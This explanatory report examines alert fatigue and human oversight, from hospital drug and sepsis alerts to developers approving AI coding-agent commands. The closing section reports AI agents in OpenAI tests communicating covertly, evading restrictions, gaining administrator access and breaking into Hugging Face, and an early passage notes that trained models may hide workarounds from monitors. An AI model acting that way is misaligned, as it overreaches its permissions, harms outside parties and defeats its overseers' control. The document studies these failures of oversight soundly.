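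Training, like thyroid surgery, can have side effects. A model trained to avoid flags may learn to hide its workarounds instead of giving them up, so a fall in flags would not be enough to show that the training worked. Staff would need to look for workarounds without relying on the monitor, for example by checking login records.

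## Do frequent alerts make people miss the cases that matter?

Finding a dangerous disease early doesn't help the patient if the doctor dismisses the result. Researchers often blame dismissed alerts on alert fatigue, a term that covers at least four different problems.

- People may have too little time to deal with every alert.
- They may stop reading an alert because they have seen it many times before, which psychologists call habituation.
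- They may become readier to answer "nothing there" because real cases are so rare.
- They may defer to the machine, accepting its false alarms and overlooking whatever it fails to flag.

Time pressure and habituation depend on how many alerts a person receives, while rarity depends on how many of those alerts are real. Deference to the machine can lead people to miss cases it didn't flag.

### Too little time

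In 2010, Singh and colleagues surveyed primary care clinicians in the US Veterans Affairs health system about alerts in their electronic records, such as notices of abnormal test results. According to I.M. Matters' *‘Information overload’ may cause missed EHR alerts* (2013), 2,590 of the 5,001 invited clinicians replied. The median clinician reported 63 alerts a day.

| Clinicians' answers | Share |
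|---|---|
| The number of alerts is excessive | 86.9% |
| They receive more alerts than they can manage effectively | 69.6% |
| The alert system makes it possible to miss test results | 55.6% |
| In the past year, they missed an abnormal result and a patient's care was delayed | 29.8% |

In focus groups described in *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, one doctor estimated receiving 60 to 70 alerts a day and spending two to three minutes on each. That comes to between two and three and a half hours a day, and the doctor had no time scheduled for it. Some colleagues came in at weekends to catch up.

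In Singh's survey, clinicians who felt they had more alerts than they could manage had 2.2 times the odds of reporting a missed result that delayed care. But the number of alerts they reported had no relation to missed results, which the simple theory that more alerts lead to more misses doesn't easily explain. The clinicians' counts may have been too rough to show a relationship, or one clinician may have time for 63 alerts a day when another does not. Clinicians who remembered missing a result may also have been more likely to describe themselves as overloaded because of it.

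Other problems mattered about as much. Clinicians who found the record system easy to use had 36% lower odds of reporting a missed result. Those who worried about alerts going to a colleague covering for them had 86% higher odds. Reducing the number of alerts would not by itself fix confusing software or unreliable handovers.

Surveys can also overlook people who have given up on alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, one participant reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were ineffective and staff did not rely on them.

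### Repeated alerts

Hospital software alerts doctors when they prescribe a drug that could interact badly with another or cause an allergic reaction. Doctors override an alert when they prescribe the drug anyway. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. The review found no relation between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode.

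Ancker and colleagues tried to distinguish between two explanations for why doctors override alerts. If doctors are overloaded, those with more work or more uninformative alerts should accept fewer alerts. If doctors become habituated, they should respond well to a new alert at first and then less and less. The researchers examined the records of 112 clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York, including about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders, such as to offer a flu vaccine.

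Clinicians were less likely to accept reminders when they received more of them per visit and when more of them were repeats. Those who saw more patients or had more visits were no less likely to accept alerts. With each additional reminder per visit, the acceptance rate fell by 30%, so a clinician who accepted 19% of reminders, about the median, would be expected to accept 14%. With each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, acceptance fell by a further 10%. Repeats for the same patient in the same year made up 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug alerts.

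The evidence for habituation was much weaker. Only one of six newly introduced reminders showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. It was for the flu vaccine, which more patients had probably received elsewhere by later in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation, and an earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite did find a decline. Doctors in that trial received alerts about patients who might join a clinical study, and their response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

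People who dismiss repeated alerts may be sticking to a sensible earlier decision rather than becoming habituated. Clinicians who overrode the first drug alert for a patient overrode 99.9% of the repeats, compared with 58.4% if they had accepted the first one. A doctor who has decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together has good reason to override the same alert at every renewal.

### How many overrides are mistakes?

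Overriding an alert can be the correct decision. The clinicians in Ancker's study accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, but many of the alerts they dismissed may have been wrong or irrelevant. Doctors often know things about a patient that the software cannot read. The study also counted a reminder as accepted only if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the suggested order form, so a doctor who ordered the same test another way would be counted as ignoring it.

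A higher acceptance rate also doesn't prove that people are paying more attention. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. One explanation they suggested is that nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology. If so, they may have been less confident about disagreeing with the software.

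Suppose a doctor receives 1,000 drug alerts, of which 50 warn of a real danger. A perfect doctor overrides the other 950, a rate of 95%, which is close to the top of the published range. A careless doctor might also override 950, but accept 25 false alerts and dismiss 25 real ones. About 97% of the careless doctor's overrides are correct, yet they include half of the real warnings. To tell the two doctors apart, someone has to identify the 50 real warnings and check whether each doctor accepted them.

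Ancker and colleagues could not check whether each override was justified across more than a million alerts, so they say that overrides are often justified but don't estimate how often. They cite a smaller study in which experts reviewed patients' charts to find inappropriate overrides of drug interaction alerts. The only factor associated with those mistakes was the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time. This comes closer than the override rates to direct evidence that trivial alerts crowd out important ones. It is still a correlation, and patients who set off many alerts at once may also be harder to treat.

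### When there is almost nothing to find

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for dangerous items in simulated baggage scans. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the volunteers' miss rate rose about fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

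The leading explanation is that people stop looking sooner and demand stronger evidence before they call something a target. In some experiments, people may also get so used to pressing the "nothing there" button that they press it before they have finished looking.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say that nothing was there, but they could tell targets from harmless items about as well as before. In effect, they needed stronger evidence before reporting a target. This shift was no smaller among professionals than among novices.

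The true effect may be smaller than the average in these studies. Larger studies found smaller shifts, which can happen if small studies with unimpressive results go unpublished. The effect was stronger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Without feedback, some experiments found no shift, and in related tasks people instead began to count milder cases as targets. A reviewer who seldom learns whether a flag was right might therefore start to escalate trivial cases instead of missing serious ones.

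Most of these experiments took place in laboratories, but Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists in a working clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing the additions. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, in a single session of about three hours.

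| | Clinic (about 1% cancers) | Test session (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal mammograms called suspicious | 20% | 27% |

The 30% represents 15 missed cancers. These cancers were visible, since in the test session all six radiologists found the same seven, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the test session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient would suffer from a needless recall. Evans and colleagues reply that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

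The false alarm rates suggest that rarity does not explain the whole difference. Under the standard model of such decisions, a higher threshold that raised misses from 12% to 30% should have cut false alarms from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. Some of that gap could be chance, because the sample had just 50 normal mammograms, but the radiologists may also have been less accurate in the clinic for other reasons, such as interruptions.

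People may miss even rarer targets more often. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed a very large number of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had much less practice at recognising the rarest items, so they may have missed some through unfamiliarity.

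For someone who reviews flags, how rare bad transcripts are depends on the share of flags that are correct. In the earlier example, that share was about one in 1,100 at the lenient threshold and one in 18 at the strict one. If reading transcripts resembles searching scans, reviewers would recognise a larger share of the bad transcripts in the strict queue than in the lenient one, even with unlimited time for both. Ranking the flags and reading only the top 100 would remove this advantage of the strict threshold too.

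### Deferring to the machine

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast scans. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system but in fact prepared by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

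| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even radiologists averaging more than 15 years' experience gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) shows that this group had only five radiologists. The AI was also wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and the ratings had no consequences for patients. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging points out that the study did not test the radiologists without AI. Some of the drop in accuracy could therefore reflect harder mammograms.

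In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI had marked a bulging blood vessel that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without the mark and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both times. Experience may therefore keep people from being misled by false alarms, although each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings.

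People who defer to the machine can also miss what it does not flag. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. They appear to have treated the lack of a prompt as a sign that nothing was wrong. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

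When the AI makes few errors, its help can outweigh this harm. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, also covered by Sánchez, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each scan without AI. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group, so screening with AI found more cancers without missing more. The trial did not measure how many of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed.

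People also defer to other people. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### Exam proctors and false accusations

In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) tested whether people defer to AI flags while doing their ordinary jobs. The researchers work for Duolingo, whose online English exam uses an AI model to flag test takers whose typing suggests that they are copying from another source. Proctors then watch a recording and decide whether to uphold the flag. The researchers attached fake flags to sessions that had already passed review and mixed those sessions into the proctors' work without telling the proctors.

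In the first run, in early 2025, proctors rejected only half of the fake flags. Duolingo then told proctors to stop counting irregular typing as evidence and to uphold a flag only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. In a second run that July, they rejected 71% of the fake flags.

The model wrongly flags about 1% of honest test takers, or about 100 in every 10,000. Proctors would uphold about 50 of those 100 flags at the first rejection rate and 29 at the second. The real figures could be higher, because the researchers put their fake flags on sessions that the model had not found suspicious, whereas real false alarms come from typing that does look like copying.

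Over the same period, the share of genuine flags that proctors rejected rose from 9% to 13%. Some of those flags were probably false alarms too, so the increase may include correct decisions as well as missed cheating. The runs also used different sessions several months apart, so it is hard to credit the new instructions with the whole improvement.

Proctors deferred to some flags more than others. In the first run, they rejected 68% of fake flags on American, Canadian and French test takers but only 18% of those on Chinese test takers. In the second run, the figures were 87% and 71%. Each group had only 17 to 30 people, but the gap in the first run is large and suggests that proctors accepted a flag more readily when it matched a suspicion they already had.

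Proctors upheld many flags that had no basis, while the New York clinicians dismissed nearly every drug alert. One possible reason is probability matching, in which people respond to an alarm about as often as they expect it to be right. Ancker and colleagues mention this as an explanation for why people ignore unreliable alarms. By the same reasoning, people would accept most flags from a monitor that is usually right, including its occasional mistakes. But the two jobs also differ in that a doctor usually knows the patient and has chosen a drug before the alert appears, while a proctor starts with the flag and a recording of a stranger.

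### The Epic sepsis model

A system can raise many alerts and still miss most cases, even if nobody ignores an alert. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies record software to many US hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. The model updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The table below shows what their results imply at an alert threshold of 6.

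| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The sepsis model raised an alert in 18% of all stays, but in only 33% of those with sepsis. A random 18% of stays would have included about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model did less than twice as well as chance. About 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that doctors would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

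Doctors were already treating most of the 843 patients whom the model correctly flagged as having sepsis. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so about one in 38 of all the patients it flagged had sepsis that doctors were not treating promptly.

Alert fatigue cannot explain the 1,709 cases without an alert. The model missed those because it was inaccurate, with an AUROC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, partly because the company identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when doctors intervened. A model tested that way can score well by flagging patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a later evaluation in which the model's performance fell from 87% to 63% when data recorded after doctors suspected sepsis was excluded, and to 53% when data recorded after they ordered a blood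 culture was excluded.

Some evidence suggests that staff also stopped responding. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses reported receiving too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. At another health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023. These facts don't show how many septic patients went untreated because someone ignored a correct alert. Staff may have read alerts without acknowledging them, or already known about the sepsis.

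Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can train on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It did better than the first version at all four, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The University of Michigan took part in both studies.

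| At the University of Michigan | Version 1 (2021 study) | Version 2 (2026 study) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis who had an alert | 33% | 60% |
| Patients without sepsis who had an alert | 17% | 17% |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis | 12% | 13% |

The new version caught nearly twice the share of sepsis cases while raising false alarms on the same share of patients without sepsis. Still, only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis, mainly because it was less common in the newer study, at 4% of visits instead of 7%. The two studies also defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough. At the other three systems, between 20% and 26% of alerted patients had sepsis.

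Those figures count each patient once, but the model scores patients repeatedly. If staff responded to every score above the threshold, they would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

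As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version of Epic's model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second. The 2026 study did not examine whether the new alerts saved lives. Sepsis alerts apparently can, since a trial of TREWS, a system Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive care doctors, found lower sepsis mortality. TREWS differs from Epic's model in its data, its definition of sepsis and the support given to staff, so better alerts may not be the only reason for its better results.

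### What the experiments did not vary

Rarity has the strongest experimental support of the four explanations for alert fatigue, with dozens of laboratory comparisons and one test in a working clinic. The evidence on deference also comes mostly from experiments, though many were small and used unusually high rates of machine error. These experiments varied how common targets were or whether the machine was right, but not how many alerts people received.

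The evidence on alert numbers is mostly correlational. Lack of time is a plausible cause of missed results, and it must be a cause when alerts take more hours to review than the staff have. But Singh's survey, which relied on clinicians' memories, found no link between missed results and the number of alerts clinicians reported. The evidence for habituation is mixed. Responses to alerts declined over time in one trial, but Ancker's study of six reminders found no clear pattern.

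A direct test would give doctors the same alerts about real dangers and vary the number of other alerts. But adding only false alerts would make real dangers a smaller share of the total as well as harder to get to in time. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give some doctors more real and false alerts in the same proportion, and give others extra time.

If a hospital removed half of its alerts at random, doctors would have more time for each, but real dangers would be just as rare among the rest. If it removed only false alerts, real dangers would make up a larger share of the rest, and doctors should miss fewer of them. Doctors might also trust the system more, and check less carefully when it is wrong or gives no alert.

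## Do people who supervise AI agents approve without reading?

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to free up disk space. Before deleting a folder, the agent shows the developer the command and waits for a yes or no. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began to replace most of its approval prompts with an automated check.

An approval prompt differs from a monitor's flag in several ways. A developer who rejects a harmful command at the prompt prevents the harm, while someone who reviews a flag afterwards can often only limit it. Prompts appear whenever a command is of a type that needs permission, whether or not it looks suspicious, so nearly all of them may be harmless. The developer also wants to finish a task, and the agent does nothing until they answer, whereas a flag reviewer's job is to review flags. But the developer knows what the agent was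 supposed to do, which a reviewer has to work out from the transcript.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from earlier in 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company thinks such a high rate suggests many users click through by reflex.

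They may, but a high approval rate alone doesn't prove it. When Anthropic ran its automated check on 10,000 actions taken by its own employees' agents, the check blocked 0.4%, and Anthropic counts even those as false alarms. Permission prompts cover riskier actions than average, but if dangerous commands are nearly that rare among them, a user who read every prompt and judged it correctly could still approve more than 97%. The approval rate would be the same if the user rejected the wrong few prompts, and the same problem applies to judging the doctors who override 95% of drug alerts.

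Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts a task, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than commands. But a user may reject a plan to change just one of its many parts. A command is usually a small step in a task the user has already agreed to, so there is less to disagree with.

The approval rate also leaves out commands that run without a prompt. About 62% of users had at some point turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts off. Within Anthropic, most employees let Claude Code change code and run simple commands, such as tests, without asking.

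Turning prompts off is not always careless. A developer who runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, has less reason to check each command. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble.

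### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic tested whether people read prompts before approving them. The participants were 1,053 paid professional testers who believed they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run that command, because only the text had changed.

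Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

The drop over the session, which looks like fatigue, accounts for only about 36 of the 910 approvals. If every tester had done as well as those who saw the command early, about 179 would have refused it instead of 143. Even those 36 may not all be due to fatigue, since Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing at random. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, and they may have been less careful from the start.

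The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where none of their own files were at risk, so they may have cared less than they would at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result to promote the automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, but the comparison does suggest that most of the commands were recognisable as dangerous.

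Anthropic had already noticed something similar among its own staff. Its February 2026 Risk Report says that employees' review of commands is weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the user's request. The report says this is likely because the overwhelming majority of reviews turn up nothing malicious, so employees are not very cautious. Anthropic gives no figures, but this explanation fits the experiments in which people missed more targets when targets were rare.

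### When reading the prompt is not enough

Some approval prompts don't contain enough information for a good decision. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a standard command for the job. Its effect depends on instructions stored in the project, so it can be harmless in one project and destructive in another.

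*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about how agents handle files. Human approval played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action (some reports involved both). One such prompt was for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

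These reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often approval fails. But they show that urging users to read more carefully would solve only part of the problem, because to judge the second command properly, a user would have to open the file and read the code, perhaps for several minutes, before answering each such prompt.

### What developers say they do

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approve seven kinds of agent action without close review. About 64% said they often do so for at least one kind.

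| Developers | Often approve at least one kind of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully review most or all of the agent's code | 61% |
| Review code less carefully | 67% |
| Know of a security or privacy problem involving agents | 70% |
| Know of no such problem | 43% |

The difference between the first two groups is small enough to be due to chance. Developers who read an agent's code carefully may therefore still approve the commands it runs with little scrutiny, even though a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

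The other comparison is more surprising, because we might expect people who know about the dangers to be more careful. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to check approvals less closely.

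The 64% sounds worse than it is, because it includes a developer who approves web searches without reading them but reads every command that deletes something. For any single kind of action, the share who often approved without close review ranged from 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36%, for using the internet or connected tools. The developers also reported their own habits, and they may not be typical, because the researchers recruited them through LinkedIn and a paid survey site.

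Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in the code, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files. They may be more careful in general, or they may be used to having something specific to check.

### Turan's tiring reviewer

If people pay less attention with each prompt, more prompts could make a system less safe. Turan explored this with 125 agent actions, many chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups (83 actions) as dangerous.

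The guard scores each action with simple rules and a language model, and sends those that score above a threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at about the 65th, and stays there.

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Reviews at the 20% level | Dangerous actions that get through |
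|---|---|---|
| 80 of 125 (64%) | about 15 | 42% |
| All 125 | about 60 | 57% |

In Turan's simulation, when there are 80 escalations, some dangerous actions run without review because the guard scores them too low. With 125, nothing skips review, but the reviewer is worn out for almost half of the cases, which does more harm than the missed reviews.

Sending the reviewer fewer actions helps in the simulation because the guard's scores keep many harmless ones out of the queue, so the reviewer reaches the dangerous ones sooner. Fatigue alone would not produce this result. If the guard picked the 45 unreviewed actions at random, the reviewer would catch fewer dangerous actions than by reviewing everything, since even an exhausted reviewer catches one in five and an unreviewed action is never caught. A company whose guard doesn't score dangerous actions higher than harmless ones would not become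 safer by escalating fewer actions.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve without measuring any human reviewers. Apart from that curve, the results depend on one person's labels. The majority verdict of Turan's three simulated reviewers matched those labels only 74% of the time.

Turan's curve also seems to overestimate how much reviewers catch at the start. Its reviewer begins by catching everything, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If real users are like the testers, a company that only cut the number of prompts would still have users who miss most dangerous commands. An attacker could also deliberately exploit a person's limited attention.

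### Do agents wear down the people who supervise them?

Turan's reviewer would presumably recover after a night's sleep, but Mitchell and colleagues worry about a more lasting decline, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer".

Their argument starts from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. A programmer who lets an agent write all the code may gradually lose the skill to see what is wrong with it, and a beginner may never acquire that skill. Agents also produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can follow, so the programmer understands less and less of what is going on.

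Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Developers often train models on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, and developers treat those approvals as evidence of good work, models may learn to write smooth summaries that are easy to approve without thinking.

The evidence is stronger that people take shortcuts when they supervise agents than that their abilities suffer lasting harm. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. For lasting harm, they rely largely on work about other uses of automation, including a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay with a chatbot is quite different from deciding whether an agent should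 run a command. Mitchell and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and they call for more research on how far these abilities decline in practice.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference is real and makes adaptation harder, but adaptation is still possible. The experienced Claude Code users who interrupt more often may have adapted.

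Still, people could become better at steering an agent without becoming better at spotting danger. In Wu's survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Agents often misunderstand tasks or head in the wrong direction, so developers get plenty of practice at noticing it.

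### Why careful checking gets more expensive

People may also approve without reading because checking isn't worth their time. As an AI system makes fewer mistakes, it becomes more expensive to motivate people to look for them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

Suppose a careful check always catches a mistake but takes effort that the reviewer values at $1. The employer can see whether the final result is right but not whether the reviewer checked, so it pays a bonus for every correct result. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, a reviewer who never checks loses the bonus one time in ten. Checking is then worthwhile only if the bonus is at least $10.

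| How often the AI is wrong | Smallest bonus that makes a $1 check worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $10 |
| 1 in 100 | $100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 |

In general, the bonus must be at least c/p, where c is the cost of a check and p is the AI's error rate. Because nearly every result is correct, the employer pays the bonus nearly every time.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if pay depends only on how accurate the results are, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the error rate p approaches zero, even with more complicated bonus schemes. The cost may grow more slowly than 1/p.

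The employer can give reviewers a reason to check by planting errors and paying them for each one they catch. If one case in 50 contains a planted error, a $50 bonus per catch makes checking worthwhile for a reviewer who values the effort at $1 per case. The bonuses cost the employer an average of $1 per case, however reliable the AI becomes. But reviewers must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, or they will look only for the planted ones.

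The same reasoning applies to a developer's time, even though nobody pays developers for each correct approval. Suppose a careful check takes 30 seconds and one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous. The developer then spends about 83 hours on checks for each dangerous command. If the damage would take a day to repair, approving every prompt and repairing the occasional damage is quicker. The developer's employer may disagree, especially if a bad command could leak customers' data, but the developer decides whether to check. Unlike fatigue, this would explain why people approve dangerous commands even when they are rested.

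Bastani and Cachon's result comes from a model in which people respond to pay and effort. Professional pride or the fear of blame could keep some people attentive for less pay, though according to Wharton's summary, norms alone are not enough when AI rarely fails. There is some evidence that people do slacken. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. But they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, so less effort does not always mean that people simply accept what the AI suggests.

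Taken at face value, the model implies that a company might sensibly choose a less reliable AI system because it keeps people alert, or give up on human checks and accept occasional failures. Wharton's summary recommends systems with predictable weaknesses, so that people know when to pay attention. For example, if a coding agent made mistakes only with databases, people would need to review only its database commands carefully before approving them.

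### What EU law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, people must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, intervene, and override or disregard the output. They must also stay alert to automation bias.

The requirement was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force a week earlier postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For systems built into products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing industry group. Ordinary coding agents generally fall outside these categories, so Article 14 will not cover most of the approval prompts described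 here.

Where the rules do apply, they specify what overseers must be able to do, but not the minimum share of dangerous actions they must catch. Mitchell and colleagues criticise governance frameworks because they barely address whether a person can realistically meet such demands at every decision. Anthropic's testers could have refused the planted command, but 86% of them approved it.

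## When real warnings about AI agents went unheeded, was volume the cause?

The dangerous command that Anthropic's testers approved was staged, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents actually broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had already seen at least three signs that agents were getting around their restrictions. If staff had too many alerts to handle, we would expect them to have left those signs unread in a queue or closed them after a glance. The technical report OpenAI published in August describes neither.

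### Three warnings before the break-in

The agents were in training or taking cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had intended to keep many of them off the internet and apart from one another. A warning about them could fail because no monitor raised it, because nobody looked at it, or because someone who saw it misjudged it or didn't pass it on.

| Date (2026) | Signal | Response | What went wrong |
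|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the July response do not know about the message board | Not passed on |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about activity in the research network | Responders trace it to agents in a test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | Seen but misjudged |
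| 5 July | Monitoring raises an alert after an outage | Responders repair the weaknesses they find, and tests resume on 7 July | Acted on in part, with key facts not passed on |
| 8–18 July | Agents regain internet access and break into Hugging Face | OpenAI's account mentions no alert to its staff | Missing |
| 19 July | A security tool raises an alert about unusual use of credentials | Staff begin stopping the tests and discover the link to Hugging Face the next day | Nothing, but the break-in is over |

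None of these signals was unseen, which is the failure an overflowing queue would most directly cause.

It is unclear why the May sighting went no further. The team may have thought it unimportant, in which case the first failure was also one of judgement, or it may not have known whom to tell. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

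The alert of 27 June is harder to explain by overload, because responders investigated it in some depth. They identified the test behind the activity and found that agents were using the message board. But they didn't find evidence until 5 July that agents had gained administrator access to a shared software service the day before the alert. Overload could still have contributed, since people with a long queue might well stop at the first plausible explanation.

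The setting may also explain why warnings went unheeded. Agents in a cybersecurity test are supposed to attack software, so activity that would be alarming on an ordinary office network can look like the test working as intended. Staff who are used to seeing these attacks would find it hard to tell a permitted one from a forbidden one, even if they received only one alert a week.

By 5 July the agents had caused an outage that nobody could overlook. OpenAI took the affected service offline, removed the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. But its leaders did not yet understand that agents had been communicating and sharing ways around the restrictions. They repaired a piece of software when the larger problem was the agents' behaviour. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early the next day.

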